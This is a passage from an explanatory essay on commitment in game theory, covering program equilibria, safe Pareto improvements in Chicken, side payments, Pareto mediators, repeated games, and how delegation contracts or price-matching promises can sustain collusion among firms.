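Merzoni shows that ordinary profit-and-sales contracts can also sustain 15 units each if the parties can renegotiate them once, publicly, before production. Each manager's fixed pay is just high enough to keep him in the job as long as the rival firm limits its output. If the rival's owner switches to an aggressive contract, the manager expects to earn less than he could elsewhere and threatens to leave. Both firms then rewrite their contracts and end up with the usual 288 each, so the owner who deviated does not get the 703. But the same threat sustains any equal output from 15 to 24 units, so Merzoni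 has to assume that the owners will see the most profitable one as the obvious choice.

### Instructions that depend on other instructions

Merzoni also reports Katz's 2006 finding that principals can cooperate if their contracts can refer to each other. Computer programs are a simple way to write such contracts. In a program game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses a move. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) credits R. Preston McAfee with a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

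The table uses the original payoffs, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1.

| | Matching program | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both players submit the matching program, both programs cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to submit the matching program, called a program equilibrium. Unlike a bare promise to cooperate, the matching program can't be exploited, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself.

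Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and many other outcomes are possible. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, cite a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues for two players whose contracts can depend on each other. Under that result, any mixture of outcomes can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can hold them to, which is 1 in this game.

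For example, two identical programs could use a shared random number to make Row defect alone 60% of the time and both players cooperate otherwise. Row would average 4.2 and Column 1.2. Column would still accept this, since any other program would earn Column at most 1. Conditional instructions therefore turn a game with one bad equilibrium into a game with many equilibria, and the players may disagree over which they prefer.

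The matching program is also fragile. Two programs that differ by a single character would defect against each other, even if both players meant to cooperate.

### Agreeing without predicting what would have happened

A unique bad equilibrium makes it easier to agree on something better. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma know that they will get a payoff of 1 without an agreement, so both can see that mutual cooperation is better. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) contrast this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve.

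| | Column dares | Column swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Row dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Row swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

This game has two pure equilibria, and each driver wins in one of them. If the drivers tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would get 3 on average and they would never crash. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve expects to get 5 and would refuse the coin toss, and even a driver who doesn't think so has a reason to claim they do.

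A safe Pareto improvement avoids this argument. It changes the game so that every player ends up at least as well off, however the original would have been played. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the example of two countries that might fight over a desert with oil reserves. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to claim the desert. The countries could jointly instruct their commissions not to raise an army, but to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions would then face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same choices, but a clash would no longer do any harm.

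The change is safe only because the commissions are instructed to treat the clash as a disaster. If they cared only about the real consequences, they would have less reason to give way, and a country that would have won the desert peacefully might then face a rival claim.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments between the players. Suppose Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column would never concede in the original game, because swerving is always better. But conceding creates a larger total, which the players can share if they can commit to payments. Before the game, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine their moves and payments. The resulting payoffs are:

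| | Column writes "dare" | Column writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Row writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Row writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If only Row writes "dare", for example, Column concedes and Row pays Column 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash with probability 5/12. Each payoff is 2.5 plus half the original payoff, so the players have the same reasons for each choice as before. Both players do at least as well in every cell as in the original game, so both can accept the change even if each expects to win. In simulated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that safe improvements are much more common and larger with payments than with earlier methods.

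The same reasoning can help an outsider who sets the rules for other people. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) compares two versions of Chicken, where the second doubles every payoff in the first and adds 4. An outsider who wants the best for both players can choose the second version without predicting who will swerve.

All of this assumes that people or programs will play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect how people play, and writing "dare" on paper may well feel different from driving at someone. Different safe improvements may also favour different players. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever one the other side demands, since most of them remove the worst outcome and so benefit everyone.

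DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs. Suppose two programs have to schedule a meeting for their users. The first slot gives the users 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, the third gives them 1 each, and no meeting gives them nothing. If each program holds out for its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Under the proposed solution, the programs first compute the outcome of these default choices. If it is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it.

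They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, a player does at least as well by being willing to settle for the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. An important assumption is that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. The result sets a floor, but the users could still end up in the third slot, with a total of 2 instead of a possible 4.

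### When one side's commitment is enough

In the Temptation Game, Player 1 can make both players better off just by making a binding promise not to take the resource. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Row made a binding promise to cooperate, Column would defect, and Row would get 0 instead of 1.

A conditional promise could work if Row saw Column's move before choosing and had to copy it. Column would then get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column would cooperate. But something would have to stop Row from defecting after Column cooperated.

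Principals can also make cooperation conditional by changing their agents' preferences. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a proposal by Amartya Sen, later developed by Werner Raub, in which each principal instructs an agent to prefer cooperating if and only if the other agent cooperates. If only one principal does this, both agents still defect, so that principal neither gains nor loses. If both do, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, so the agents still have to coordinate.

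One player's commitment can create new conflicts if the players must also settle another issue. In a longer version of the Temptation Game, two robots also choose between two projects, and each player prefers a different one. If Player 1's robot refrains from taking the resource, the projects' values to Player 1 change, and Player 2 may worry about ending up more often with the project they like less. Player 1 can prevent this by also instructing the robot to value the projects as if it were still taking the resource.

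Player 1 might instead use its commitment power to demand the best possible deal for itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that people often retaliate against commitments that force an unfair result on them, as responders do in the ultimatum game. A commitment that is safe for both sides gives the other player no such reason to retaliate.

### Payments, mediators and repetition

Players can also promise each other money before they play. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Defecting while the other cooperates gains a player only 2, which is less than the payment they would lose, so both cooperate. The payments cancel out, and each gets 3.

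However, each player can gain by making a different promise. Row could promise to pay Column 3 if Row cooperates, and 1.1 if Row defects while Column cooperates. The first promise makes defecting Row's dominant strategy, despite Column's offer of 2.1. With the second promise, Column gets 1.1 by cooperating when Row defects, rather than 1 by also defecting. Column therefore cooperates, and Row gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9.

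Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie found in 2005 that such promises don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when players know each other's payoffs and contracts cost nothing. The outcome depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 5, Row's scheme would earn only 2.4, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

A mediator who acts for the players can do more than one who only recommends moves. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes games in which each player chooses a move and decides whether to let a mediator replace it. One kind of mediator chooses the best outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise uses the players who did delegate to punish those who didn't. This punishment can hurt everyone. For example, if one person refused to let a booking service choose their restaurant, the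 service might punish them by sending all its other users to the restaurant they picked, overcrowding it for everyone.

Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, changes the delegating players' moves only if this leaves none of them worse off. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma choose to defect but delegate, the mediator makes both cooperate, and each gets 3 instead of 1. If only one delegates, nothing changes, so delegating never makes a player worse off in a two-player game.

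In larger groups, though, a player can sometimes do better by not delegating. The old outcome also remains possible, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. In simulations with learning programs, the Pareto mediator produced much higher total payoffs than the punishing mediator. When its estimates of the programs' payoffs were wrong, the programs stopped delegating, and payoffs fell to about the level expected without a mediator.

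Repetition can replace a formal commitment if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability *d* of another, and that both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. Cooperating earns a player 3/(1 − *d*) on average, while defecting immediately earns 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Players can't sustain cooperation this way if everyone knows the game will last exactly a hundred rounds.

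Repetition can also help with hidden effort. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, proves that if a principal and an agent care enough about the future, the repeated game has equilibria arbitrarily close to any efficient behaviour they both prefer to the one-round equilibrium. In the earlier hidden-effort example, a project succeeded 80% of the time with effort and 40% without. One failure is weak evidence of shirking, but over a hundred projects an agent who never worked would have about 40 successes instead of 80. The weakness is again that the repeated game has many equilibria, always including the one-round equilibrium repeated forever.

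### Who enforces the commitment?

Matching programs only work if each player can be sure that the other will run the program it submitted. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that program games are idealised, because the games assume that programs can read each other's code exactly and that everyone agrees to take part. As partial equivalents, they suggest climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass similar ones, and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that make one payment conditional on another.

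Contracts between people usually need a court to enforce them, and the parties may later want to cancel a punishment that would hurt them both. Baliga and Sjöström point out that cancellation is less of a problem if the punishment is a fine paid to a third party, like the outsider in Holmström's team. A fine only transfers money, so the third party has no reason to waive it.

Large groups may not be able to sign a single contract. Watson shows in *Contractual Chains* that a suitable contracting institution can bring any game close to efficiency if the network of people who can contract with each other is connected. The institution uses penalties for cancelling and assurance contracts, which protect signers from having to cooperate when others don't. But someone still has to run the institution and enforce the contracts.

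Courts have good reason not to help the Cournot owners escape their dilemma, because the escape is collusion at their customers' expense. If each firm cuts output from 24 units to 15, the owners gain 324 in total, but the price rises from 52 to 70 and customers lose 702.

But they may not need a court. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price is making a commitment much like the matching program, because a rival cannot become cheaper by cutting its price. If firms can observe each other's prices and write such promises into their terms of sale, they can sustain any price from the competitive level up to the monopoly level. Customers enforce the promise when they ask for the lower price. Managers' contracts may be even harder to police. In Merzoni's model, the contracts that sustain collusion pay managers more when profits are higher, which looks like ordinary performance pay.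 He suggests that antitrust authorities should examine delegation as a possible anti-competitive practice.
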